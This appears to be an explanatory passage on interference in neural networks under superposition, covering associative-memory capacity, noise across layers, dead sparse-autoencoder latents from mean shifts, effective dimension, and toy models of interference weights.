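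Suppose a matrix stores 16,384 random pairs at d = 4,096, and its input x is a new random direction with no stored answer. Each coefficient uᵢ · x has an average square of 1/d. The output is the sum of 16,384 nearly perpendicular vectors of length 1, each multiplied by its coefficient, so its squared length is about 16,384/4,096 = 4. Its length is therefore about 2, twice that of a stored output.

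Its reading on any one stored output is nevertheless small. The dot product of Wx with v₁ is

u₁ · x + (the sum, over every other pair i, of (uᵢ · x)(v₁ · vᵢ)).

The first term has variance 1/d. Each term in the sum is a product of two independent overlaps, with variance 1/d², and there are about P of them. The standard deviation of the reading is

√(1/d + P/d²) = √(0.00024 + 0.00098) ≈ 0.035.

The output vector is long because it has small components in many directions, and only a small part of its length lies along any one direction. Even the largest of the 16,384 readings should be only about 0.15.

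For comparison, the stored input u₁ gives a reading of 1 on v₁, give or take 0.03, and an output of length about 2.2. The readings easily distinguish a stored input from an unrelated one, but the output length barely does, because an unrelated input gives an output of length 2. A long output is therefore poor evidence that the input is stored in the layer.

The matrix can hold far more pairs than it has dimensions. When P is large, the noise on a reading is about √P/d. By the same reasoning as for features, the matrix can hold about d²/(8 ln P) pairs before false outputs cross a threshold of ½, or about 174,000 pairs at d = 4,096. The capacity grows with the number of weights, d², rather than with the width.

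This matrix is the linear associative memory, which Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson described independently in 1972. It recalls perfectly when the stored inputs are perpendicular and with "crosstalk" when they are not. John Hopfield's 1982 network uses a similar matrix but pairs each stored pattern with itself. Each neuron repeatedly sums its weighted inputs and sends the sign of the sum, +1 or −1, to the other neurons until no value changes.

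In a Hopfield network with N neurons and P random patterns, the input to each neuron consists of a signal of size 1 and interference of about √(P/N), following the same √(k/d) rule. Taking the sign removes any interference smaller than the signal. At 0.14 patterns per neuron, the interference outweighs the signal in about 0.4% of neurons, and the network can still settle close to the stored pattern. At somewhat higher loads, wrong neurons create enough interference to flip others, and recall collapses. The number of patterns the network can store is proportional to its width because each neuron has to be nearly right by itself, whereas a reading along v₁ averages over all d coordinates. Hopfield networks can also settle into stable blends of several stored patterns, called spurious states.

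### How noise builds up over layers

In a deep network, the readings from one layer contain interference, and the next layer's weights pass on that error along with the signal. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues require that some fixed linear readout give each feature's value, 0 or 1, to within an error ε on every input. They show that having a threshold that separates inputs with a feature from inputs without it isn't enough, because the gap between the two groups can be so small that a further layer cannot compute "A and B", even though A and B are each detectable.

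Under that condition, one layer can compute "A and B" for every pair of features with far fewer neurons than pairs. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it responds only if at least two of its features are present. To read "A and B", the next layer averages the many neurons that receive both, so a single false response caused by other features has little effect. When few features are present, these false responses are a small part of the average.

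Repeating such layers would let the error grow, possibly exponentially. Hänni and colleagues follow each one with a correction layer that reduces the noise in a set of zeros and ones. This works for up to about d^1.5 features, ignoring logarithmic factors. A network that alternates the two kinds of layer can run a computation much wider than itself to almost any depth, failing on a negligible fraction of inputs. The results hold in the limit of very wide networks. Shi and colleagues note that one of the construction's logarithmic factors is about 25 billion for a million features.

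Correction of this kind is possible because the features are either present or absent. The function

ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 1.5)

is 0 for any x below 0.25 and 1 for any x above 0.75, so it completely erases errors of up to 0.25. A single ReLU cannot do this on both sides. ReLU(2x − 1) also sends 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, but it doubles any error around 1 at every layer. And no function can clean a feature whose strength may take any value, because a small error looks just like a slightly different strength.

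*Circuits in Superposition*, a 2024 research post, extended the approach from logic gates to arbitrary small networks, or circuits, packed into one large network. It concluded that how many circuits fit depends on the large network's number of weights, not neurons. Its noise calculation was correct for one layer but wrong for several, because the errors grew too much from layer to layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) presented a design that avoids this growth and kept the main conclusion.

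Suppose a network of width d contains T circuits, each c neurons wide, and k of them are active on a given input. In the first layer, ordinary interference from the roughly kc neurons in active circuits disturbs the inactive circuits by about √(kc/d). The larger problem arises in the second layer. Inactive circuits should have activations of zero, but their weights are still part of the weight matrix and act on the error. Because the weights of all T circuits do this, each layer multiplies the error by about √(Tc/d). In superposition, Tc exceeds d, so this factor is greater than 1 and the error soon overwhelms the signal.

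The 2025 design relies on the flat part of the ReLU. Each circuit must ignore small inputs when it is inactive, so a neuron that serves only inactive circuits stays at zero and passes no noise on. Noise can then travel only through neurons that an active circuit is using. What gets back into the active circuits is about

√(kc/d) × √(Tc/d) = (c/d)√(kT).

This error grows with the square root of depth, like a random walk, rather than multiplying from layer to layer. Keeping it small for every circuit on every input limits T to about d²/(k²c²), apart from logarithmic factors. A layer can store exponentially many features, but the number it can compute with grows only as the square of its width. The associative memory has the same scaling. Shi and colleagues report a similar limit, proved by Adler and Shavit, for networks that must be able to compute any chosen list of "A and B" features. Adler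 and Shavit's proof counts the bits needed to specify the computation, which the weights have to hold.

Independence matters as much here as it did for a single reading. Linsefors and Bushnaq spread each circuit neuron over several network neurons and let any two circuits share at most one of them. They also reshuffle these assignments at every layer. Without reshuffling, the same circuits would disturb one another at each layer, so their errors would be correlated and the total error would be much larger. They noticed this problem only when they wrote the code.

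The follow-up post *Rotations in Superposition* (2025) tested the design on a network with weights set by hand. It packed 557 four-neuron circuits (2,228 neurons in total) into layers of 1,000 neurons. Each circuit had to rotate a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle at every layer, but only if an on–off signal was 1. With one circuit active, the average error was lower than that of a trivial guess for four of the five rotations, and all 557 circuits had lower error than the guess for the first two. With three circuits active, at least one circuit failed on the first rotation.

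The errors also grew faster than the theory predicted. The on–off signals pass through the step function given above, which erases errors up to 0.25. Once the noise exceeded that, inactive circuits began to switch on. Their neurons let through more noise, which switched on further circuits, a cascade the post calls a "seizure". The theory assumes that inactive neurons stay off, so it fails once spurious activations become common. Errors compound in a similar way in a Hopfield network loaded past its capacity.

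*Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025) gives a construction with no error for the simpler task in which exactly one circuit is active on each input. For the general design, one of the researchers reported that the predictions held while T(c/d)² was below 0.004. At a width of d = 1,000 and c = 4 neurons per circuit, the limit is T = 250 circuits. These have 1,000 neurons in total, so they need no superposition. If the same ratio held at a width of 10,000, the limit would be 25,000 circuits with 100,000 neurons, ten times the width. Results from small hand-built networks may therefore underestimate what large ones can do, though neither the theory nor this test shows that training finds such a design.

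## Noise levels measured in trained networks

An absent feature's reading has a standard deviation of |h|/√d across many random directions on one input. A real detector instead reads many inputs along one fixed direction. The same rule would apply to it if activation vectors were spread evenly over all directions, but in trained networks they share a common component and vary much more along some axes than others. The common component gives a detector the same error on every input, and the uneven variation makes chance overlaps larger than 1/√d.

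### A constant shift in every reading

Let μ be the average activation vector at a layer, taken over many inputs. The reading along a direction w then splits into two parts:

w · h = w · μ + w · (h − μ).

The first part is a shift, which is the same for every input. Only the second part varies with what the input contains.

For isotropic random directions, the argument used for |h| applies to each part separately. The shift has a standard deviation of |μ|/√d from one direction to another. The varying part has a standard deviation of about |σ|/√d, where σ is the list of the standard deviations of the d coordinates, so that |σ|² is the average squared distance of h from μ. The ratio of the two is

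γ = |μ|/|σ|,

which Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, use to measure how far the mean dominates a layer.

The average of |h|² is |μ|² + |σ|², so the old rule predicts the total noise correctly. The constant shift accounts for γ²/(1 + γ²) of this average, which is half at γ = 1 and 99.6% at γ = 15.

The shift μ changes which detectors produce false detections. Suppose the threshold is three standard deviations above zero. With no shift, each unrelated direction crosses it on about 0.13% of inputs. At γ = 15, about 0.13% of directions cross it on nearly every input, and the others almost never do. The number of false detections per input doesn't change, but they come from the same few detectors every time. The error is easy to remove once μ has been measured, because a bias of −w · μ cancels the shift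 exactly.

### Random latents that never fire

An SAE normally starts training with random directions and zero biases, so its initial latents are a sample of random detectors. Simon and colleagues studied why some SAEs end up with many dead latents, whose output is never above zero. In identical SAEs, almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, a protein structure prediction model.

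The cause was present before training. In the affected layers, a few coordinates had large values that hardly changed from input to input, which made |μ| large. A latent pointing away from μ has a large negative shift, and the ReLU sets its output to zero for every input. Training cannot adjust the latent's own weights, because a latent with no output has no effect on the error.

The share of such latents follows from γ alone. A latent escapes if its varying part exceeds the size of its negative shift on at least one input. If the varying part is Gaussian, its largest value over N inputs is about C standard deviations, where C is the point that a Gaussian exceeds with probability 1/N. For 100,000 inputs, C is about 4.26. A latent is therefore dead if its shift is below −C|σ|/√d. The shift is itself Gaussian, with standard deviation |μ|/√d, so the dead share is

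Φ(−C/γ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below z. The width d cancels. The number of inputs matters little, since C rises only from 3.72 for ten thousand inputs to 4.75 for a million.

If a latent w is dead because its shift is too negative for any input to overcome, its opposite, −w, has an equally large positive shift and fires on every input.

| γ | Constant share of the squared reading | Latents that never fire | Latents that always fire | Latents that depend on the input |
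|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.001% | 0.001% | nearly all |
| 4.26 | 95% | 16% | 16% | 68% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 39% | 39% | 22% |

The latents that always fire do so before they have learned anything, so their activations are purely spurious.

Many SAEs keep only the k largest outputs on each input. When γ is large, these always come from the same latents, the ones with the largest shifts. For k = 64 and 8,192 latents, the share of dead latents becomes Φ(2.42 − C/γ), because only 64 of the 8,192 shifts lie more than 2.42 standard deviations above zero. At γ = 15 this gives 98%, which is about what Simon and colleagues found in AlphaFold3 before training.

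### How well γ predicts real layers

The formula closely matched artificial activations. Simon and colleagues then tested it on 19 models of text, images, proteins and DNA, using ten million tokens for each and 454 combinations of model and layer. The rank correlation between γ and the share of dead latents at the start was 0.82 for latents killed by the ReLU and 0.89 when the competition was included. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a layer with a higher γ always had more dead latents. They did not fit the formula to the data, so these correlations strongly support the mechanism. The problem of dead latents was worst in protein and image models. For every language model in the set, they could train an SAE with no dead latents.

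The result depends on scaling all activation vectors to the same length before measuring γ, as Simon and colleagues do. Otherwise, a few very long vectors inflate |σ| and hide the common mean. Without this scaling, the correlation within the image model DINOv3-7B changed from positive to negative (−0.61).

The Gaussian assumption fails in some layers. In layer 29 of the protein model ESM3, the largest varying part among 100,000 inputs was typically 8.0 standard deviations, compared with the 4.3 expected under the Gaussian assumption. According to the formula, a latent with a shift of −6 standard deviations should be dead, but in this layer it occasionally fires. In the worst layers of ESM3 and a related model, the formula overstated the dead share by 5 to 15%.

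These heavy tails also affect false detections. The earlier estimate of 0.3 false detections per input, for 50 features and a threshold of 4.5 standard deviations, assumed a typical length for h. On any single input, readings along isotropic directions are very nearly Gaussian, so values of 8 standard deviations must come from inputs whose activation vectors are unusually far from the mean. Many unrelated detectors will give false detections at once on those inputs.

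### High cosines between unrelated inputs

A common mean also makes the activation vectors of unrelated inputs more similar. Researchers call a set of vectors anisotropic when its vectors are spread unevenly across directions, often concentrated in a narrow cone. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reviews several proposed causes, including the training objective, uneven word frequencies and the attention mechanism, and notes that some earlier conclusions rest on fragile measures of anisotropy.

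If all the input vectors have the same length, the average cosine between two independent inputs is γ²/(1 + γ²), because their average dot product is |μ|² and the average squared length is |μ|² + |σ|². This is the same number as the constant share above. Any layer with γ above 3 has an average cosine above 0.9. The values that Simon and colleagues measured imply an average of about 0.98 in a middle layer of ESM3, where γ is about 8, and about 0.996 in AlphaFold3. GPT-2, with γ below 1, should have an average below 0.5.

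Noise levels can also be high in language models. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) studied how ten language models represent questions that mix two languages. Its baseline was the cosine between the activation vectors of random pairs of questions with different answers, which can be close to 1 in lower layers.

Part of that probably comes from averaging. Park and colleagues represent a question by the average of its tokens' activation vectors, which preserves the common mean but cancels much of the variation. If 20 tokens varied independently, averaging them would raise γ from 1 to 4.5 and the typical cosine from 0.5 to 0.95. Tokens in one question are not independent, so the real effect is smaller, but cosines between sentences are still not comparable to those between single tokens.

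Centring, which subtracts μ from every vector, makes the average dot product between independent inputs exactly zero. Park and colleagues instead rescale each cosine s using the baseline b, as (s − b)/(1 − b). With a baseline of 0.95, a raw cosine of 0.97 becomes 0.4. The rescaled cosine equals the cosine after centring if the vectors' deviations from the mean are all equally long and perpendicular to it. Otherwise the two can differ, and when b is near 1, rescaling also magnifies small errors in s. Park and colleagues plotted raw values layer by layer for a similar reason.

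Subtracting a single mean does not always remove the similarity between unrelated inputs. *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear gap between the activation vectors for text and those for images in models that generate both. The overall mean falls between the two groups, so after centring, two unrelated texts would still lie on the same side of it and have a positive cosine on average. The paper's steering vectors avoid this problem because each is an average difference between paired inputs of the same type, which cancels the common part.

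### What centring does for an SAE

If the shift causes dead latents, removing it should reduce their number. Simon and colleagues set the SAE's initial bias to the centre of the activations, which has the same effect as subtracting that centre from every input. The share of dead latents before training fell from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3.

Training could in principle learn the same bias, but only slowly. When the input vectors are long, a small change in a latent's weights has a large effect, while the effect of changing the bias doesn't depend on input length. The surviving latents therefore learn to reproduce the mean before the bias does, which removes most of the gradient that would move the bias. In three models with a high γ, the bias had moved less than 0.3% of the way to μ after 100,000 steps. On artificial data with γ of 30 or more, 75 to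 90% of latents were still dead after two million steps.

Centring also improved the latents that survived. On ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048 latents had good detectors for 100 of 187 known protein properties, while an uncentred one with 8,192 latents had them for only 73.

The choice of centre can strongly affect the dead share. In one layer of the image model DINOv3-B, a few extremely long vectors pulled the average away from the rest. Subtracting that average raised the dead share from 58% to 92%. Subtracting the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, reduced the dead share to zero.

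Centring failed on the middle layer of one model, the DNA model Evo1, where 73% of latents were still dead before training, compared with 96% without centring. Four of the layer's 4,096 principal components accounted for 99% of the variance. (Principal components are perpendicular axes, ordered by decreasing variance, along which the data's coordinates are uncorrelated.) Latents that happened to align with those four axes outcompeted the others on every input.

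### Uneven spread and the effective dimension

Evo1 is an extreme case of something that affects every layer. Let x and y be two independent centred vectors, and let λ₁ to λ_d be the variances along the principal components. The dot product is x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x_dy_d. Squaring it and averaging removes the cross terms, because coordinates along different components are uncorrelated. Each remaining term averages λᵢ², so

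average of (x · y)² = λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d² = tr(Σ²).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, the table of how the coordinates vary together, and tr (the trace) is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The average squared length of each vector is λ₁ + … + λ_d, or tr(Σ). Dividing by the typical lengths gives chance cosines a standard deviation of about

√tr(Σ²) / tr(Σ) = 1/√D, where D = tr(Σ)²/tr(Σ²).

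The effective dimension D replaces d in the isotropic rule. If all d variances are equal, D equals d. If 100 components share all the variance equally, D is 100 and chance cosines have a standard deviation of 0.1, whether the layer has a thousand or ten thousand dimensions.

A single strong axis can greatly reduce the effective dimension D. If one component of a 4,096-dimensional layer holds 10% of the variance and the rest is spread evenly, then D = 1/(0.1² + 0.9²/4,095), which is about 98. The noise estimate based on D is only approximate here, because it assumes that all vectors have typical lengths. Large cosines are also more common than in a Gaussian with the same spread.

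An isotropic random direction has a typical overlap of 1/√d with any vector, however unevenly the activations vary. Covariance-matched random directions typically overlap more with the activations because they favour the same axes. Directions computed from activations, such as the difference between two inputs' activations or the average over a small group, tend to favour these axes too, so 1/√d underestimates the overlap expected by chance for them. The choice of baseline can also determine the result of a perturbation experiment.

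Simon and colleagues report a related measure, the effective rank, which uses the entropy of the variance shares. It is never smaller than D, so it gives a lower bound on the size of chance cosines.

| Layer | Width d | Effective rank | Isotropic chance cosine, 1/√d | Covariance-matched chance cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 768 | 350 | 0.036 | at least about 0.05 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 18 | 1,024 | 318 | 0.031 | at least about 0.06 |
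| AlphaFold3 | 384 | 31 | 0.051 | at least about 0.18 |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 1 | 4,096 | 5 | 0.016 | at least about 0.45 |
| Evo1, layer 14 | 4,096 | 3 | 0.016 | at least about 0.6 |

Each is the layer of its model where centring works least well, so other layers may be better. In these layers, the two language models (GPT-2 and Pythia) have chance overlaps at least one and a half times the isotropic value. Among 100,000 random directions, the closest to a given one has a cosine of about 0.16 when D is 768, the isotropic case, but about 0.23 when D is 350. A best match of 0.2 would therefore look real if the space were assumed to be isotropic, even though chance could explain it if D is 350.

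Whitening, which rescales every principal component to the same variance, restores D to the full width. With whitening, no latents were dead before training in any model that Simon and colleagues tried, including Evo1. But whitening also gives components that hardly vary as much weight in the SAE's training as those that vary most, and the meaningful structure may not be in the components that hardly vary.

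### Whether learned directions are scattered at random

A network's own features need not be arranged like random directions. Training could spread them out to reduce interference or bunch related ones together.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) measured the overlap between feature directions in the last layer of language models. This layer scores every possible next token by taking the dot product of the final activation vector with a vector for that token. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and its vector as the feature's direction. With over 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, the directions must overlap. In four families of models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the mean squared cosine between token vectors fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions.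 Isotropic random directions would give 1/d, but the measurements were noisy and Liu and colleagues did not fit a line to them.

This rules out heavy bunching overall, but it doesn't distinguish random placement from placement that minimizes overlap. For 50,257 tokens in 768 dimensions, the smallest possible mean squared cosine is only 1.5% below the random value. The average would also change little if overlaps between related words, like the one between "December" and "Christmas", were common. If every token had ten close relatives with a cosine of 0.5, the mean squared cosine would rise by only about 4%.

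Liu and colleagues also trained small networks to compress 1,000 artificial features into 10 to 100 dimensions, where every overlap can be measured. When the features were about equally common, the best-represented ones had more uniform overlaps than random directions do. When some features were much rarer than others, the rare ones had larger overlaps, and in some cases their directions were nearly parallel. A rule based on random directions would overstate the noise for common features and understate it for rare ones.

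They also argue from how prediction error depends on width. If interference causes much of a model's error, and squared overlaps shrink as 1/d, the error should shrink as 1/d too. After allowing a separate constant for each combination of model family and test text, they found that the error of real language models fell as 1/d^0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent. This agrees well with the prediction, but wider models in these families are also deeper and have more parameters of every kind, so the trend doesn't establish that interference is the cause.

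Token features at the network's output are a special case. Borobia and colleagues measured SAE dictionaries from inside trained models and found somewhat more overlap than in random sets. The two results suggest that learned directions are close to random on average, with extra overlap that reflects what the model has learned.

### Neurons with one main job

Late in 2026 several groups questioned whether networks rely on overlapping directions as much as this picture assumes. If each feature had its own neuron, features would not overlap within a layer of neurons, because each neuron is a separate coordinate. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that a language model's activity can be described as sparsely with its neurons as with SAE latents.

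Cammarata examined neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and describes the essay that gives these estimates as a working hypothesis based on preliminary audits.

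The figures depend on how many weak activations are counted. Interference is usually weaker than a real feature, so an audit of strong activations could miss most of it. However, Cammarata's examples of weak activations are mostly on topics related to the neuron's main one. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories of other voyages. Random overlaps would produce activations on unrelated topics, so chance does not look like the main cause in these neurons, though the examples may not be typical.

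The 1% figure from Shone and Dunlap concerns what a neuron adds to the model's output, not what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both before a mention of the writer of the fourth Gospel and before a mention of John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Judged by its output, this neuron has a single meaning, but anyone using it to detect discussion of the Bible would get a spurious activation from a text about hacking. A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested single neurons as detectors of harmful text. They generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

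Even noise-free neurons would interfere with one another downstream. In a standard transformer, every layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which has d dimensions. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, so 36,864 neurons write into 768 dimensions. Their output directions can't all be orthogonal, and the resulting noise depends on how many neurons are active at once.

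*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, argues that this number is small. In a model that routes each token to a few groups of neurons, keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen groups raised prediction error by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) objects that these figures came from a single model, and measures how many neurons 23 open models need for the same small increase in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold.

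The width of those models grows only about eightfold, from 640 to 5,376. If the neurons' contributions were equally strong and pointed in random directions, then by the √(k/d) rule, interference relative to one neuron's contribution would be about one and a half times larger in the largest model than in the smallest. This estimate is crude because real contributions are far from equal, but it gives no reason to expect larger models to have less interference just because they use a smaller share of their neurons.

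## Toy networks in which the true features are known

The Titanic neuron's weak responses to other voyages could mean that its feature is broad, or they could be interference. Nobody can tell for certain without a full list of the model's features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the same obstacle for a weight-based measure of superposition, which requires knowing how the true features map onto neurons.

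In a toy network, the researcher creates the features. Every input is a list of feature strengths, so if a feature's strength is zero but its output is positive, the activation is certainly spurious.

### Features squeezed through a narrow layer

Elhage and colleagues built the standard example in 2022. Each input lists the strengths of n features. A strength is zero with a fixed probability, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network adds up the features' vectors to form h, as in the sum given earlier, but h has only d dimensions, fewer than n. It then reads each feature back along the same direction:

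output i = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ).

Training adjusts the directions and the biases to make the outputs match the inputs, with errors on important features counting for more. The vectors wᵢ can have any length here, but after training their lengths are near 1 for features that the network represents and near 0 for features that it drops.

Without the ReLU, training kept the d most important features, in perpendicular directions, and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, the result depended on how rare the features were. In a network with five features and two dimensions, training kept only the two most important when features were usually present. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

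The earlier example of two features with opposite directions in one dimension shows why rarity matters. Suppose each feature is present, at strength 1, with probability p. When the features share the dimension, the outputs are wrong only if both are present, so the average squared error is 2p². If the network drops one feature and outputs zero for it, the error is p. Shi and colleagues conclude from this comparison that sharing gives the lower error when p is below ½. They also note that outputting a constant would do better than outputting zero for the dropped feature. If that constant is p, the error falls to p(1 − p), and sharing is better only when p is below ⅓. For small p, the error from dropping a feature is roughly proportional to p under either choice, while the error from sharing is proportional to p².

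Each feature in the pentagon overlaps its two neighbours with a cosine of 0.31 and the other two features with a cosine of −0.81, so a single feature at strength 1 gives its two absent neighbours a reading of 0.31. A bias large enough to remove these false readings would also set any feature with a strength below 0.31 to zero, and training produced only a slight bias. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), which uses the same kind of network, counts positive overlaps as the harmful ones because they make spurious activations more likely.

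Trained arrangements can differ greatly from random ones. In a network with 400 possible features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that training kept about 60 features, arranged in opposite pairs, over a wide range of sparsity. Each feature had an overlap of −1 with its partner and about 0 with the other 58. Random directions would give each feature overlaps of about 0.18 in magnitude with all 59 others, half of them positive. The √(k/d) noise rule assumes many small overlaps of both signs, so it does not describe these networks.

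The learned directions also depended on which features occurred together. Features that always occurred together ended up perpendicular if there was room, and side by side if there was not. Features that never occurred together tended to end up opposite each other. With two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, where the features within each set always occurred together, the features in each set were nearly perpendicular to one another, and almost all the overlaps were between the two sets.

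One network, trained to output the absolute value of each feature using a hidden layer of ReLU neurons, learned a more elaborate way to suppress a spurious activation. Some of its neurons handled two features with unequal weights. Suppose a neuron receives feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and passes its activation to the outputs for A and B with weights ½ and 2. When A is 1 and B is absent, the neuron's activation is 2, which adds the correct 1 to A's output but a false 4 to B's. In such cases, a second neuron subtracts enough from B's output to make it negative, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

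### Connections that serve no purpose

An overlap between two features also acts as a connection between them. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats the 2022 network as a very simple circuit, in which input feature j affects output i with weight wᵢ · wⱼ. The paper calls this a virtual weight because the network computes with it without storing it. Ideally, each feature would have a virtual weight of 1 to its own output and 0 to every other output. When features overlap, many of the weights to other features' outputs are nonzero, and these are called interference weights.

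The same problem arises between any two layers that represent features in superposition. With n features in each layer, there are n² virtual weights, one for each pair of features, but the network has far fewer actual weights. Setting the actual weights to produce useful connections therefore produces useless ones too. A researcher tracing how the network works may find a strong connection from "dog" to "French" and look for a reason for it when there is none. Finding the correct features doesn't solve this, because the useless connections are between correct features.

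The first experiment used 100 features, 20 dimensions and a 2% chance that each feature was present. The network had 10,000 virtual weights, and only the 100 that connect a feature to itself were useful for the task. It computed all of them from 2,000 stored numbers. If all the vectors had length 1, the squared interference weights would add up to at least 100 × 80/20 = 400, by the formula given earlier, so the size of a typical interference weight would be at least 0.2.

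Olah and colleagues then trained a second network from a different random seed, which changed both the initial weights and the sample of training data. They compared each virtual weight with its counterpart in the first network. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the value of an interference weight in one did not predict its value in the other. After longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly, while the interference weights still did not. An earlier Anthropic study, *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a similar pattern when comparing two language models.

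This test doesn't require knowing the ideal weights, but it assumes that interference differs between training runs. Elhage and colleagues found that correlations in the data strongly influence which features overlap, so two networks trained on similar text may share much of their interference. The test also requires matching each feature in one network to its counterpart in the other, which is trivial only when the features are the inputs.

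### When real and useless weights have the same size

In the first experiment, real weights were mostly larger than interference weights, so a researcher could ignore the small ones. This works less well in language models. For a feature that detects base64 (a way of writing data as text), *Towards Monosemanticity* had found real and apparently useless weights of the same size.

To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues gave the network a harder task with 128 features and 16 dimensions. They divided the features into eight blocks of 16 and allowed connections only between inputs and outputs in the same block. Each possible connection had a 10% chance of being included, with a random weight between 0 and 1. That gives about 200 real connections among 16,384 virtual weights. Many of the real ones are small by design, and in the trained network they overlapped in size with the interference weights.

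Each feature was present on 30% of inputs, so an average input contained 38 features, compared with two in the first experiment. This was more than twice the number of dimensions. Olah and colleagues also report that such settings were hard to find, and that this one lost some of the desired properties when they trained it to completion. Because they were searching for a toy network that resembled a language model, the resemblance shows that interference can explain the observations, but is not independent evidence that interference does explain them.

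An interference weight can be defined in two ways. Under the first definition, interference is the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value. Under the second, a virtual weight is interference if setting it to zero lowers the network's loss (the average error that training minimises) or leaves it unchanged, and useful if the loss rises. The two definitions can give different results. If a weight is 0.6 and its ideal value is 0.5, then 0.1 of it is interference under the first definition, but the whole weight probably counts as real under the second.

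Olah and colleagues mostly used the second definition and counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. This is impractical for a large model, because ten million features would have 100 trillion virtual weights, each needing its own test. They therefore compared four scores that take less computation.

| Score for the weight from feature j to output i | How to calculate it |
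|---|---|
| Size | The virtual weight itself |
| Frequency | How often j and output i are both above zero |
| Expected attribution | The average strength of j, counting only inputs where output i is above zero, times the weight |
| Target-weighted attribution | The same, but each input counts in proportion to the size of output i |

No score was fully reliable. The scores looked more promising when Olah and colleagues measured how much of the total effect on the loss the scores captured, instead of how many real weights they found, because many of the real weights hardly affect the loss. The last three scores also have the weakness that they depend on the network's own outputs, so an interference weight strong enough to activate output i by itself raises its own score.

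Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the harder experiment in *Matryoshka attribution*. They could reproduce its behaviour reliably only by fixing the input features' directions at random and training the rest of the network, so the overlaps between those directions were purely due to chance. They also object to testing weights by removing them one at a time, because weights can interact. Suppose features B and C always occur together at equal strength, and B raises A's reading by 0.5 while C lowers it by 0.5. Removing either connection alone creates an error, so both look useful, but removing both would change nothing.

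Arora and colleagues instead trained a ranking of all the weights so that the network would work as well as possible with only the top-ranked ones, however many were kept. This ranking separated real weights from interference far better than the four scores that take little compute. Removing some of the interference weights lowered the network's loss.

Olah and colleagues describe their note as very preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in all its claims. They think it quite likely that AI alignment researchers can ignore interference weights, or at least that these weights matter much less than real ones, but they say that this claim needs serious scrutiny and that they are not fully convinced.

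Ignoring interference weights is reasonable when looking for harmful behaviour that training reinforced, because the weights behind that behaviour should lower the training loss, so an analysis of the real weights would include them. Such an analysis could still miss rare failures, because the loss is an average over the training data. A connection that causes a serious failure on one input in a billion hardly changes that average, and it may not matter until someone uses the network on unusual inputs. Interference weights may also contribute to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail.

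### When overlap is useful

Interference counts as an error in all these experiments, which is right when features occur independently. Prieto and colleagues studied features with realistic correlations. Their features are the 10,000 most frequent words in a set of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common words such as "the". Each input records which of these words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The network has the same design as the 2022 one, so the true features are still known, but real text determines which ones occur together.

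An example with two features and one dimension shows how overlap can help. Suppose features A and B always occur together at strength 1 and have identical vectors of length about 0.71. The dot product of each vector with itself is then ½, and so is their dot product with each other. When both features are present, each reading is the sum of ½ from the feature itself and ½ from interference, which gives the correct value of 1. If A occurs alone, both readings are ½, so A looks weaker than it is and B appears half present when it is absent.

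Most related features occur together only some of the time. Let the features be 0 or 1, and suppose that feature j is the only source of interference in the reading of feature i, with no bias or ReLU. The overlap that minimises the average squared error is

wᵢ · wⱼ = (1 − |wᵢ|²) × (the probability that i is present when j is).

If |wᵢ| is 1, feature i's own contribution is already correct and the best overlap is zero. If |wᵢ| is less than 1, some overlap with features that usually occur with i is useful, but overlap with features that rarely occur with i adds noise.

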